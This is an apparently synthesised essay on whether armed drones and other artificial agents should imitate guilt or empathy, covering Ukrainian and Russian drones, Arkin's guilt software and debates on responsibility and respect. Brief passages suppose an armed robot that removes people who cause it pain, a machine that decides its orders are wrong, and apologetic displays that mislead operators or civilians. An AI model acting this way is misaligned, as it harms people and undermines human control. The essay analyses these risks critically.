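# Should artificial agents, including military drones, be designed to imitate empathy or guilt?

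## What it means for a weapon to imitate empathy or guilt

An artificial moral emotion is a feature designed to make a machine behave or appear as if it had an emotion such as guilt or compassion. Researchers have tried such features in companion robots and virtual counsellors. *Moral Emotions for Robots*, by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, describes guilt software for lethal military robots, which he and Patrick Ulam first published in 2009. Other engineers and philosophers have proposed that armed machines imitate the emotions that restrain a decent soldier. Critics reply that the imitation is empty, that it can mislead people about what the machine is, and that it can weaken people's command over it.

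The two sides of this debate often mean different things by "autonomous", "guilt" and especially "imitate", so definitions matter more here than usual.

### Autonomous weapons and piloted drones

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on military AI, classifies weapons by a person's role in the decisions that lead to a shot. An in-the-loop weapon does nothing without a human act, like a pistol that fires once per trigger pull. An on-the-loop weapon makes some of the decisions, but a person can always intervene; the entry's example is a rifle that times its shot at a target a person has selected. An out-of-the-loop weapon both selects and attacks targets, like a sentry gun that shoots at anything that moves in its sector.

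A sentry gun counts as autonomous because it selects its own targets while it is on, even though a commander can switch it off. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome also count as autonomous, and the people who may supervise them cannot react as fast. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair of the Geneva talks on these weapons bases the definition on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose.

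A remotely piloted drone is different, even when it looks identical from the ground, because a person watches live video, steers, and chooses what to hit. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Oleksandra Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, draws on 38 interviews and describes the kind that dominates the war in Ukraine, a small quadcopter that a pilot flies while wearing video goggles. By 2025 Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million of them a year.

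Jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, so some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that keeps the pilot connected until the end of the flight. Others carry autonomous terminal guidance, software that steers the last part of the flight without the pilot. A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon if the pilot has already chosen the target. But if the link is cut in those last seconds, nobody can call the drone off when a child runs into view, and any restraint has to come from the software.

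*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both fight with drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves, which McAuliffe calls semi-autonomous. Fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, though McAuliffe thinks hundreds or thousands of them are plausible within a few years.

Some reported cases go further. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist story about a one-off Ukrainian test two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they found, and two Russian soldiers died. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians.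 Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe people had programmed only the approximate target and AI took over on arrival. In November 2026, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* described Russian drones and missiles that keep guiding themselves after the operator's link drops, as well as Ukrainian intelligence reports of others that look for and choose their own targets.

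The typical attack drone of 2026 has a human pilot and, increasingly, software that can complete the attack. Drones that choose whom to kill appear in tests and in reports that are hard to confirm independently.

### Empathy, compassion, guilt and shame

In *The Moral Emotions*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2003) defines moral emotions as those tied to the welfare of society or of people other than the person feeling them. Events that do not affect a person's own interests can trigger these emotions, and the emotions push the person towards helping others or upholding the social order. Haidt treats both features as matters of degree, and sorts the main moral emotions into four families.

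| Family | Emotions | What sets them off | What they incline people to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemning others | Anger, disgust, contempt | Other people's wrongdoing or unworthiness | Retaliate or demand redress (anger), shun (disgust), show less regard (contempt) |
| Self-conscious | Guilt, shame, embarrassment | One's own failings and breaches of norms | Confess and make amends (guilt), hide or withdraw (shame, embarrassment) |
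| Responding to suffering | Compassion | Another's suffering | Help or comfort |
| Praising others | Gratitude, elevation (being moved by another's goodness) | Another's good deed | Repay the benefactor (gratitude), become a better person (elevation) |

Some of the moral emotions in the table are hostile, which matters in a weapon. Anger, one of Haidt's most typical moral emotions, usually leads to a wish to hit back. Contempt makes people treat its object as a non-person and weakens compassion. A drone with a faithful copy of all four families might be much more dangerous than one with none. Proposals for armed machines therefore call for only some of these emotions, mostly guilt and less often compassion or empathy.

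A guilty person condemns a particular thing they did, while an ashamed person condemns themselves. In Haidt's account, guilt makes people want to apologise, confess and repair the damage, and shame makes them want to disappear. An engineer has to choose which of the two to imitate, even if the machine feels nothing. Software modelled on guilt would need to trace a harm to one decision and change whatever produced that decision. A drone that just stopped firing after an accident would look more like an ashamed person.

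Human guilt also has a bias that nobody would want in a weapon. Haidt, drawing on a large research review, reports that people feel guilt most strongly when they have hurt someone close to them, and less often when they have hurt a stranger. Bystanders in a war zone are nearly always strangers to the soldier.

Empathy means recognising what another being feels, or coming to share it. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, a review of empathy in robots and on-screen characters, Lim and Yalçin (2026) call the first cognitive empathy and the second affective empathy. Haidt considers empathy an ability to feel whatever someone else is feeling, including boredom or rage, rather than an emotion. Compassion, by contrast, means being moved by suffering and wanting to relieve it.

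The difference between cognitive empathy, affective empathy and compassion matters a great deal in a weapon. A camera system that detects fear in a man's posture has part of cognitive empathy, and it could help a drone spare a man who is trying to surrender or find one who is hiding. Affective empathy is not much safer. A machine that copied the mood of the squad it was supporting could copy the squad's fury after an ambush. Haidt notes that even distress at someone else's pain leads some people to get away from the victim instead of helping. Advocates say they want empathy in a weapon, but their arguments usually require compassion.

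### Three things an imitation can be

Psychologists often break an emotion into parts: an event that triggers it, a facial expression, a change in the body, an inner experience, and a tendency to act. A designer can copy only some of these, so the meaning of "imitating guilt" depends on which parts the designer copies.

Suppose a drone set to attack military trucks is patrolling a supply road. It fires at a truck, and the blast kills a woman on a bicycle whom the software had not detected.

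The designer may have given the drone an *internal variable*, a quantity in the control system that changes behaviour as an emotion might. After the strike, the software compares the harm it predicted with the harm the camera now records, and because the gap is large, it raises a number labelled "guilt". While the number is high, the drone needs more certainty before it fires again, or it cannot use its heavier missiles. Arkin's software is an example of this approach. It uses a mathematical model of guilt to change the robot's behaviour so that the harmful event is less likely to recur. Nobody has to claim that the drone feels bad, since it would behave the same way if the number were labelled "penalty".

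An *emotional display* consists of words, sounds, gestures or expressions by which an agent appears to have an emotion. Here the drone might broadcast an apology to the village through a loudspeaker, or send its operator a message that begins "I deeply regret". The targeting software may not have changed by a single line, in which case the drone would fire in the same circumstances a minute later. Whatever a display achieves, it achieves in the people who see or hear it. (If the loudspeaker announces that the brigade's commander is sorry, that is a human apology which happens to come out of a machine, and it raises none of the same problems.)

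A *felt emotion* is one the drone actually experiences, so the cyclist's death would be painful for it. No one knows how to build such a drone or how to check whether it feels anything. Lim and Yalçin illustrate the difficulty with a robot vacuum cleaner. It returns to its charger when the battery runs low, which is roughly what a hungry animal does, but hardly anyone thinks it feels bad about the battery. They describe attempts to get closer to feeling, including one of Lim's robots, which links its physical states to an artificial version of the insula, a brain region involved in conscious feeling, and learns emotional associations from human caregivers. They also doubt that a preset table of bad states and matching reactions would ever amount to feeling.

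Giving a weapon real empathy or guilt might be worse than failing to do so. Lim and Yalçin point out that a robot that could really feel sorry would have to be able to suffer, and that it might then act to remove the sources of its pain, including people. That would be dangerous in a robot that carries missiles.

Each of the three can exist without the other two, but much of the debate confuses them. A guilt variable copies only a trigger and a tendency to act, so advocates can't conclude that a drone with one will behave better just because guilty people do. Nor can critics conclude that the variable won't work because the drone feels nothing, since a thermostat works without feeling cold. Some cases are borderline. An operator's screen that shows "guilt: 0.7" reports an internal variable, but the label also makes it a display of guilt. "Excess harm: 0.7" would give the same information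 without suggesting remorse.

Most drones now in mass use blow up with their target, so a guilt variable that rises after the explosion can't improve the drone's later behavior. It can help only if the lesson passes to other drones or the software reacts to predicted harm before it strikes. Guilt is easier to apply to the patrol drone in the example, which returns with unused missiles.

### Human control

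Human control is people's ability to understand, direct, stop and answer for what an agent does. Operators understand the patrol drone if they can roughly foresee how it will behave on a busy road and explain afterwards why it fired. People direct it if they set the targets, area and duration of its patrol and it cannot change them. They can stop it if someone is able to switch it off or recall it in time to make a difference. They answer for it if an identifiable person bears responsibility for the cyclist's death.

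Diplomats have arrived at much the same list. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the chair of the Geneva talks mentioned control and human judgment, effects that people can understand, and measures on responsibility (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep draft wording under which only a human can change a system's targets and mission, and people can deactivate it.

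A weapon can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A drone on terminal guidance with a jammed link may be well understood, and a named officer may answer for it, but nobody can stop it. Responsibility is the most contested condition. *Warfare* argues that today's weapons are still tools, with nothing like moral agency, and that the person who chose to use one is a better candidate for blame than the tool. It also describes the worry that a machine has no guilty mind, so criminal law cannot deter it, and that blaming the person who switched it on may seem unfair if the machine then did something unpredictable.

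If a drone imitates guilt through a variable that disables its weapons, that variable restrains the drone but also overrides a commander who wants the weapons enabled. Someone must have the authority to reset the variable, and that person could do so for bad reasons. If the drone apologises, its operator may trust it more than its record justifies, or it may seem to take on blame that belongs to a human. Whether any of this happens in practice is an empirical question.

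### What would count as evidence

The case for or against imitation depends on whether it restrains the agent, whether it makes it harder to tell what the agent is, and whether it weakens human control.

A fair test of whether a guilt variable makes a drone more restrained would compare it with the same drone using a plain safety rule instead. Showing more restraint than a drone with no safeguards would prove little. Records of human soldiers can show whether guilt and empathy restrain people in war, and so whether they are worth copying, but a machine that copies one component of guilt may not gain the same benefit. A prototype can show that engineers can build the mechanism and that it runs as designed in scenarios its builders chose. Researchers can run tests on simulated agents and language models thousands of times to measure how much a guilt-like rule changes behaviour, but the test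 settings are far simpler than a battlefield.

Whether people can tell that they are dealing with a machine depends mostly on what it displays, since they cannot see a number inside its software. A radio voice that offers terms of surrender and sounds sorry about the dead might pass for a person, while a quadcopter would not. Experiments can test whether listeners can tell the difference, and whether operators who receive an apology from a machine become slower to switch it off or quicker to excuse it. A laboratory lacks the fear and fatigue of a command post, so the direction of an effect found there is more reliable than its size.

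Philosophical argument can settle questions that measurement cannot, such as whether restraint without feeling has any moral worth, or whether a machine that cannot suffer should ever decide to kill, but it cannot be used to predict how a drone will behave. Documents from states and treaty bodies show what governments will accept, forbid or leave vague, but a government's decision to permit or ban a design does not establish whether the design works.

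## Philosophical arguments for and against giving weapons moral emotions

Philosophers disagree about whether a weapon needs emotions to make moral decisions and, if it does, whether imitated emotions would be enough. Most of them were considering future machines far more independent than a drone that completes its pilot's attack, so their arguments often apply only partly to today's weapons.

### The psychopath argument

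One way to make a machine moral is to write moral rules into its software. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen doubted in *Moral Machines* (2008) that this top-down approach could work. Rules conflict, people disagree about which should take priority, and applying even a simple principle takes an enormous amount of information about the situation and its likely consequences.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh goes further. As he puts it in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015), robots that only follow rules might be dangerous "psychopaths", so if armies are going to use autonomous robots at all, the robots had better be emotional. His argument runs roughly as follows:

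1. Moral judgement depends on emotion, which shows people what matters in a situation and moves them to act on it.
2. A machine that follows moral rules without emotion lacks moral judgement, much as a psychopath does.
3. It is dangerous to give lethal force to an agent without moral judgement.
4. So an autonomous weapon needs emotions, or something that does the same work.

The comparison with psychopaths is weaker than it looks. On one view, psychopaths can't grasp moral reasons at all. On another, they know that an act is wrong and don't care. If the trouble is not caring, a drone doesn't share it. A psychopath may shoot a prisoner because he wants something more than he wants to obey the rule, whereas a drone that runs on coded rules has no private wants to set against them. (A weapon that learns by trial and error could end up pursuing something its designers never intended, but an emotion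 it learned the same way could be just as faulty.)

The argument for moral emotions is stronger if emotion helps people understand the situation they are in. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives examples of what a weapon would have to recognise. In many places men carry guns as a matter of honour, and children climb on old tanks in playgrounds. A badly wounded soldier who has lost his unit is no longer a legitimate target, even if he has had no chance to surrender, but he may look exactly like a man lying in ambush. Sparrow thinks people often recognise such cases from context, and he doubted that a machine could do so without human-level general intelligence. He also thinks no set of rules captures why murder is evil, because its meaning depends on a wider network of moral and emotional responses. He wrote before the current generation of AI models, and his doubt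 about machines now looks weaker than his point about meaning. But even if he is right about both, a guilt variable might make a drone more cautious after a mistake without helping it tell the wounded man from the ambusher.

Because robots have no consciousness or feelings, Coeckelbergh suggests settling for the appearance of emotion. People can't inspect one another's feelings either, so human morality already relies on appearances, and a robot that learned to produce the right ones might be moral enough to take part in human life. This is a reasonable answer for a care robot, whose job is largely to communicate, but a poor one for a weapon. A psychopath can also look remorseful, so a test of appearances would admit the kind of agent that worried Coeckelbergh.

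Coeckelbergh's *Are emotional robots deceptive?* separates three complaints about emotional robots: that they intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He replies that current robots have no intentions, and that nobody objects when a children's film shows a talking bear. He thinks we should ask instead whether a robot's emotional response suits the setting. But parents choose the film and the child is not harmed by believing in the bear, whereas a villager who hears a drone apologise has not chosen to, and may be endangered by walking towards it. Coeckelbergh advises designers who want people's trust to avoid, for now, robots that provoke these complaints.

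The psychopath argument starts from felt emotion, but its conclusion is that artificial agents should display emotion. It leaves out imitating emotion with an internal variable, the only kind of imitation that engineers can build now and that could change a drone's decisions.

### A machine without anger or fear

Arkin, who built a guilt variable for armed robots, has also argued that their lack of emotion is one of their advantages. Soldiers commit atrocities out of anger, fear and frustration. Since a robot has none of these emotions and can follow rules, it could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, without needing a conscience. In Sparrow's summary of the case, Arkin adds that robots could be exposed to more danger to confirm a target, and that they would have better sensors and fewer biases.

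*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* supports Arkin with a 2006 US Army survey from the Iraq War, and calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted or had observed "staggering". On this view, a robot would only have to behave better than the average soldier, not perfectly.

Arkin can consistently want both an emotionless robot and a guilt variable, because his case against emotion concerns only felt anger and fear.

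Sparrow thinks the average soldier is the wrong standard for judging machines. An officer who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse himself by saying that other officers kill three. Soldiers can obey the rules, so people may fairly expect them to obey every time. Sparrow argues that sending a machine that will predictably break the rules makes sense only if the number of dead civilians is all that matters. That seems too strong. Armies already fire artillery knowing that some shells will land in the wrong place, and a commander choosing between two imperfect weapons has a good reason to pick the one that kills fewer bystanders, even if other things matter too.

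His doubts about rule-following are more serious, because some rules of war require judgement. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on how much destroying the target would help, whether another chance will come, and what other means are available. Arkin has suggested letting a human operator watch the robot's ethical reasoning and step in, and others would have the robot call for help with hard cases. Sparrow replies that a robot would need as much ethical skill to recognise a hard case as to solve it. I doubt this holds in general, because a junior doctor can often tell that a case is beyond her without being able to treat it. But a drone can't call for help if its radio is jammed.

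Sparrow accepts that the difficulty is smaller in some settings. Anti-submarine warfare involves few civilian targets, and military systems are relatively easy to tell from civilian ones in air combat. He says robots might even be more reliable than people in a well-chosen area. A guilt variable would make little difference in such settings, because there are few bystanders to harm.

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz reply to Arkin that some of the most destructive killing in history was calm. During the Second Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the country in drives organised like a shooting party, and counted the killed, captured and wounded in a weekly "bag". They also removed everything that could sustain the guerrillas, including women and children. Campaigns like this put people into categories, give individuals no chance to show that they don't belong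 in them, and spread responsibility across a system. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons, which select targets by matching sensor data to a profile, encourage the same kind of killing.

Their history shows that removing anger removes only one cause of atrocity, though it doesn't show that a calm machine would kill more bystanders than a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. It also points to a weakness in guilt software. Arkin and Ulam's guilt variable rises when an attack does more harm than the software predicted, but Kitchener's army did the harm it planned to do. If a drone carried out such a policy, the harm would match the prediction and the guilt variable would stay at zero.

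### Killing for the right reasons

Better software would answer many of these worries. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for an objection that would survive any improvement. They argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, and then add an argument that would apply even to a machine that always chose the right target:

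1. There is a serious moral objection to killing in war unless the killer acts for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent needs some attitude towards it, such as a belief that it counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So there is a serious moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill, even if it chooses exactly as a good soldier would.

They support the claim about reasons with the examples of a sociopath who obeys every law of war but is indifferent to the moral reasons behind them, and a racist who kills only lawful targets but does so because he hates their race. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, and more uneasy about a national policy of recruiting such men. A tradition going back to Augustine also holds that fighting justly requires a right intention.

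The examples are persuasive, but this may be partly because readers suspect that these men will eventually do something terrible. That suspicion is about behaviour, which is supposed to be held fixed in the argument. The racist also differs from a drone in having bad reasons, since a drone has no reasons at all.

Purves and colleagues think their objection always counts against an autonomous weapon, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the weapon made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept an awkward consequence. If an engineer improves a landmine so that it can recognise and spare civilians, the new mine chooses whom to kill, without having reasons. The objection therefore applies to the new mine but not to the old one, which blows up anyone who steps on it. They reply that sparing civilians would have to be weighed against the objection. I find it hard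 to give much weight to an objection that applies to a mine only once it can spare civilians.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can also say that the reasons for an attack belong to the people who use the weapons. If a commander sends a drone to destroy artillery that is shelling a town, she has a good reason and uses the drone to act on it. This argument works well when she knows roughly what the drone will hit, but less well if the drone roams for hours and picks targets by criteria that she couldn't describe. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom had helped to write the right-reasons argument, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a machine or a human kills a soldier. They also ask whether the usual worries apply equally to long-distance weapons that people guide.

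If the argument is sound, neither a guilt variable nor a display of guilt can solve the problem it raises. Suppose someone fits the sociopath with a collar that shocks him whenever he harms a civilian. He becomes safer, but his reasons for acting are no better. A guilt variable is like the collar. Only a felt emotion might supply the missing attitude, and even that might not, since someone can feel awful about a death without understanding why it was wrong.

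But this is an argument against deploying the weapon, and is no reason to leave the variable out of a weapon that an army will deploy anyway. If the variable saves lives, that adds to the considerations that Purves and colleagues accept could outweigh their objection.

### Who can answer for a machine's crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no error. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers whom to charge instead, and finds nobody:

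1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, if they warned of the weapon's limits and could neither predict nor control what it chose.
3. The commander can't, if the machine really chose its own target.
4. The machine can't, because it makes no sense to punish something that cannot suffer.
5. So it is wrong to use such a machine in war.

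Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible for deaths in war is a minimal form of respect for the people killed. In his view, killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't control but are too young to bear full blame for them. He expects machines to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army could declare the commander responsible, but it would then risk punishing officers for things they couldn't control.

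The argument applies only to machines that make real choices. Sparrow compares simpler weapons to artillery, where whoever fires accepts the risk that a shell will go astray. In a September 2026 Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, he discussed the deadly Russian drone attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station. People had chosen the station and launched the drone towards it, and the drone then tried to hit the gas tanks. He saw "not an enormous amount of choice" in that and wasn't sure that the drone was fully autonomous. If it wasn't, the people who launched it can be held responsible for the deaths, and the responsibility gap he described in 2007 does not arise. He still wants a ban, because he expects armies to hand more and more targeting decisions to machines unless people act together to stop them.

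Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial question and compare autonomous weapons with other engineered products. If a bridge properly designed for a once-in-500-years storm collapses in a worse one, there may be nobody to blame. On their view, armies may use autonomous weapons if the weapons endanger civilians less than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as technology allows. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, argues instead that the existing ethics of war is enough to settle who is to blame when such a weapon wrongfully kills someone.

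The political theorist Ross Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, also thinks that people remain responsible, but he counts this against the weapons. He distinguishes a machine that acts autonomously from one that has autonomy. The first acts without supervision but can't step outside the framework people gave it, however much it learns. Bellaby assigns responsibility for what it does by asking who had a duty of care, who knew or should have known what might happen, and whose decisions helped to cause it. Programmers who did their job well bear a little responsibility, and commanders and senior policymakers bear a lot. The soldier who presses the launch button bears almost none, because refusing would not change what the machine does. Responsibility doesn't shrink as more people share it. Bellaby objects that these people must answer for decisions they can't direct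 and may not be able to foresee.

A machine with autonomy could examine and rewrite its own principles, so it might deserve blame itself. It could also decide that its orders or the people who wrote its ethics were wrong, which makes it too unpredictable to arm. Bellaby's distinction creates a problem for the idea that guilt could make a machine responsible. A drone's guilt is a restriction imposed by its designers if the drone can't question its guilt variable, and a drone that can question it may conclude that it has nothing to feel guilty about.

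In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 28 September 2026), Schwarz says that nobody has closed the responsibility gap in a way that takes the wider moral questions seriously. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return and understands it as a relation in which people answer to other people, including those subjected to force. She thinks current work on "responsible AI" concentrates too much on whether systems comply with the law. A drone's apology would not meet her standard, even if it sounded like an answer, because no person would be answering the bereaved.

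### Machine guilt and the punishment of robots

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes Sparrow's claim that the machine itself can't be responsible. It argues that a robot working among people will make mistakes, and that human behaviour is too varied for the robot to rely on fixed rules to correct them. People learn from criticism partly through guilt. A useful military robot would therefore need "machine guilt", a state that prompts it to correct itself after doing wrong. The robot wouldn't have to feel anything, but it would have to represent that an act was wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations would have to change how it judges similar acts in future.

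Machine guilt is an internal variable, though a more ambitious one than Arkin's. People's blame triggers it, and it changes what the robot treats as wrong, whereas Arkin's variable responds to measured harm and takes away the robot's weapons. The essay describes Arkin's system as rudimentary and robots with full machine guilt as a long way off.

The case for punishing robots starts from the purposes of blame, which are partly to mark an act as wrong and partly to get the wrongdoer to admit it. Blaming a robot that had done wrong could serve both purposes if the robot could recognise the wrong when blamed and report that it was changing. It would then be responsible within its area of work, even if it knew nothing about the rest of life. People could also "punish" it by disabling or destroying it in a way that expressed condemnation. If punishing soldiers is worthwhile because it deters others,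 restores trust or teaches the offender, punishing a robot could do the same without causing pain. The essay suggests that anyone who thinks the purpose of punishment is to cause pain should ask whether that is a decent reason to punish humans.

The account of error correction is stronger than the case for punishment. Near its end, the essay concedes that engineers could make a robot correct itself as soon as people told it that it had done wrong, without punishing it. Destroying a robot makes especially little sense as a way to teach it. If a thousand drones run the same software, the one that fired is no more at fault than the 999 that would have done the same. The sensible response is to ground them all and fix the software, as airlines do with a faulty aircraft model.

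The remaining reason to punish a robot is the message this sends to other people. The essay argues that punishing a robot for a war crime would show the enemy that their lives count. Sparrow had already imagined a grieving relative asking whether the machine had been punished enough, and he thought no answer about its frustrated goals would satisfy them. Some relatives might feel differently, and people blame machines in experiments. But ceremonially scrapping a drone could also protect the officer who sent it.

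Another danger of learning from blame is that the lessons depend on who does the blaming, a job the essay gives to "relevant personnel". Decent personnel will teach the robot to spare civilians, but a brutal commander who scolds it for letting people escape will teach it that mercy was a mistake. Human soldiers can learn that lesson too, but unlike a robot trained only for the battlefield, they bring a conscience from home.

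### Respect for the people a weapon kills

An autonomous weapon might wrong the people it kills lawfully, even if someone could always be held responsible for its mistakes. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow develops this argument from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that anything we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be directed at them as a person. A soldier who considers whether someone is a legitimate target acknowledges that the person might have a right not to be attacked. On this view, if a machine chooses the target, nobody has considered that person at all, so the weapon fails to respect them, however accurate it is.

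Sparrow raises the best objection to his own argument, which is that perhaps the robot is only a tool and the relationship that matters is between the people it kills and the officer who launches it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually doesn't know who is there either, and if she can respect her targets, the officer who launches a robot can too.

Sparrow then falls back on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on how a society understands it. Sparrow says most people already feel that sending a robot to kill expresses contempt for human life. As long as they feel this way, using one is disrespectful, and a treaty could ban it on that basis. He admits this makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer". Opinion might change as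 people get used to the weapons, and the argument would then lose its support.

Emotional displays matter most in the debate about respect. If respect depends partly on what people take an act to express, a drone that sounded sorry could make its killings seem less contemptuous, even though the army would have changed only how they appeared. The display could also backfire, since many people would find a recorded apology from the machine that killed their son more insulting than silence.

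The lawyer Christof Heyns, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, objects that a person facing a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. Cognitive empathy in a drone could help a little by giving people something they could do to save themselves, but they would still be giving a signal that the drone's designers had decided to accept. A soldier can be moved by something nobody planned for, though how often soldiers are moved is an empirical question.

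### If the guilt were real

Several of these arguments suggest that only real emotion would be enough. Under the psychopath argument, weapons would need moral feeling, and Sparrow holds that punishment requires the offender to suffer. But real guilt hurts, so an army that succeeded in building it would have created a weapon that could suffer and sent it to war.

Sparrow argues that punishing a machine would make sense only if its suffering mattered in the way a person's does, so that we would owe it compensation if we punished it for something it hadn't done. Such a machine would be a moral person, and its death in battle ought to trouble us as much as a human soldier's. This would undermine armies' reason for wanting robots, which is to fight without risking their soldiers. Lim and Yalçin question whether a robot's pain would be necessary and whether any benefit could justify it.

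The essay in The Gradient proposes building robots that can't feel pain. Engineers could leave out the sensors that detect damaging heat, pressure or chemicals, on which much human pain depends. Some people can sense pain without finding it unpleasant, so it should also be possible to build a machine that detects damage without finding it unpleasant. This may well work for bodily pain, but guilt doesn't depend on such sensors. The essay assumes without argument that machine guilt could serve the same function as human guilt without being unpleasant.

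If a weapon's "guilt" is only a number that rises and disables a missile, it is fairly safe to assume that the weapon feels nothing. That assumption becomes less safe as designers copy more of what happens in a guilty person. According to Renic and Schwarz, some advocates of autonomous weapons want machines to take over the burden of killing so that soldiers don't have to live with what they have done. If the machines really felt guilt, they would have to bear that burden themselves.

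## What empathy and guilt do in human soldiers

Advocates of armed robots blame anger and fear for much of the wrongful killing in war, and critics such as Human Rights Watch credit compassion with preventing some of it. Both claims about human behavior could be right. But the case for designing weapons to imitate guilt or compassion is much weaker if neither emotion does much to restrain soldiers.

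### Anger and misconduct in Iraq

A US Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 American soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. Its main job, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), was to assess the troops' mental health and the care available to them. The force's commander also asked for questions about battlefield ethics, which earlier surveys in the series had left out. The team chose units that had seen the most combat, as Jelinek (2007) reported in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*, so the results don't describe the average American serving in Iraq.

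The ethics questions covered attitudes to insurgents and civilians, conduct, willingness to report comrades, and training. Arkin lists twelve findings from the survey in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. The table gives four of them, plus a figure on torture from Jelinek.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
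| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would allow torture to get important information | 36% | 39% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops admitted mistreating noncombatants, which meant stealing from them, damaging their property needlessly, or hitting or kicking them (Wood 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues 2011) later reported somewhat higher figures for soldiers alone, with 13% having damaged property, 6% having hit or kicked someone, and 37% having insulted or cursed at noncombatants. The ethics questions about conduct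 did not cover killing civilians, so these figures measure everyday brutality, which is serious but is not what people mainly fear from an autonomous weapon.

Arkin concludes from the survey and from older accounts of atrocities that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in the horror of battle, "even when trained". The findings on anger and loss best support his argument, because a robot would feel neither anger nor grief. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and troops who had lost a team member reported more violations.

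But the team surveyed each person only once, so the results can't show whether anger caused the misconduct. Combat could have caused both. A soldier who has just lost a friend to a roadside bomb is probably angry. He is probably also searching family homes in a dangerous district, where he has far more chances to hit a civilian than an angry clerk on a large base does.

Later research makes this more plausible. The Army's 2007 follow-up, known as MHAT V, covered 2,195 soldiers. Misconduct rose over roughly the first nine months of a deployment, and the amount of combat soldiers had been through accounted for the rise. Warner and colleagues surveyed 421 soldiers from one brigade and found that post-traumatic stress predicted mistreatment only until they allowed for combat exposure. They didn't run the same test on anger, so anger may still matter in its own right. An older study of Vietnam,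 which Arkin calls "staggering", has a similar pattern. All the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. (The study counts witnesses together with killers, so nobody can work out from it how many men killed.)

Soldiers also may not report their own misdeeds honestly. The surveys were anonymous, and the researchers hoped that asking about hitting someone "when it was not necessary" would encourage honesty, but the phrase also let each soldier decide what had been necessary. The Army team wrote the ethics questions itself, and MHAT V warns that nobody had validated them.

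None of the survey's ethics questions measured compassion or guilt, so it can't show whether adding guilt to a weapon would help. At most, it supports keeping anger out, which engineers can do by not adding it.

The acting Army surgeon general, Gale Pollock, drew almost the opposite lesson from the same figures. Wood quotes her telling reporters that good leadership was keeping troops from acting on their hostile thoughts. She overstated this, since about a tenth of the troops had admitted to mistreatment. Still, she had noticed that many soldiers who didn't feel respect for noncombatants behaved as though they did, which Arkin's list obscures. Fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, yet on Warner and colleagues' figures at least eight in ten reported neither hitting one nor damaging property.

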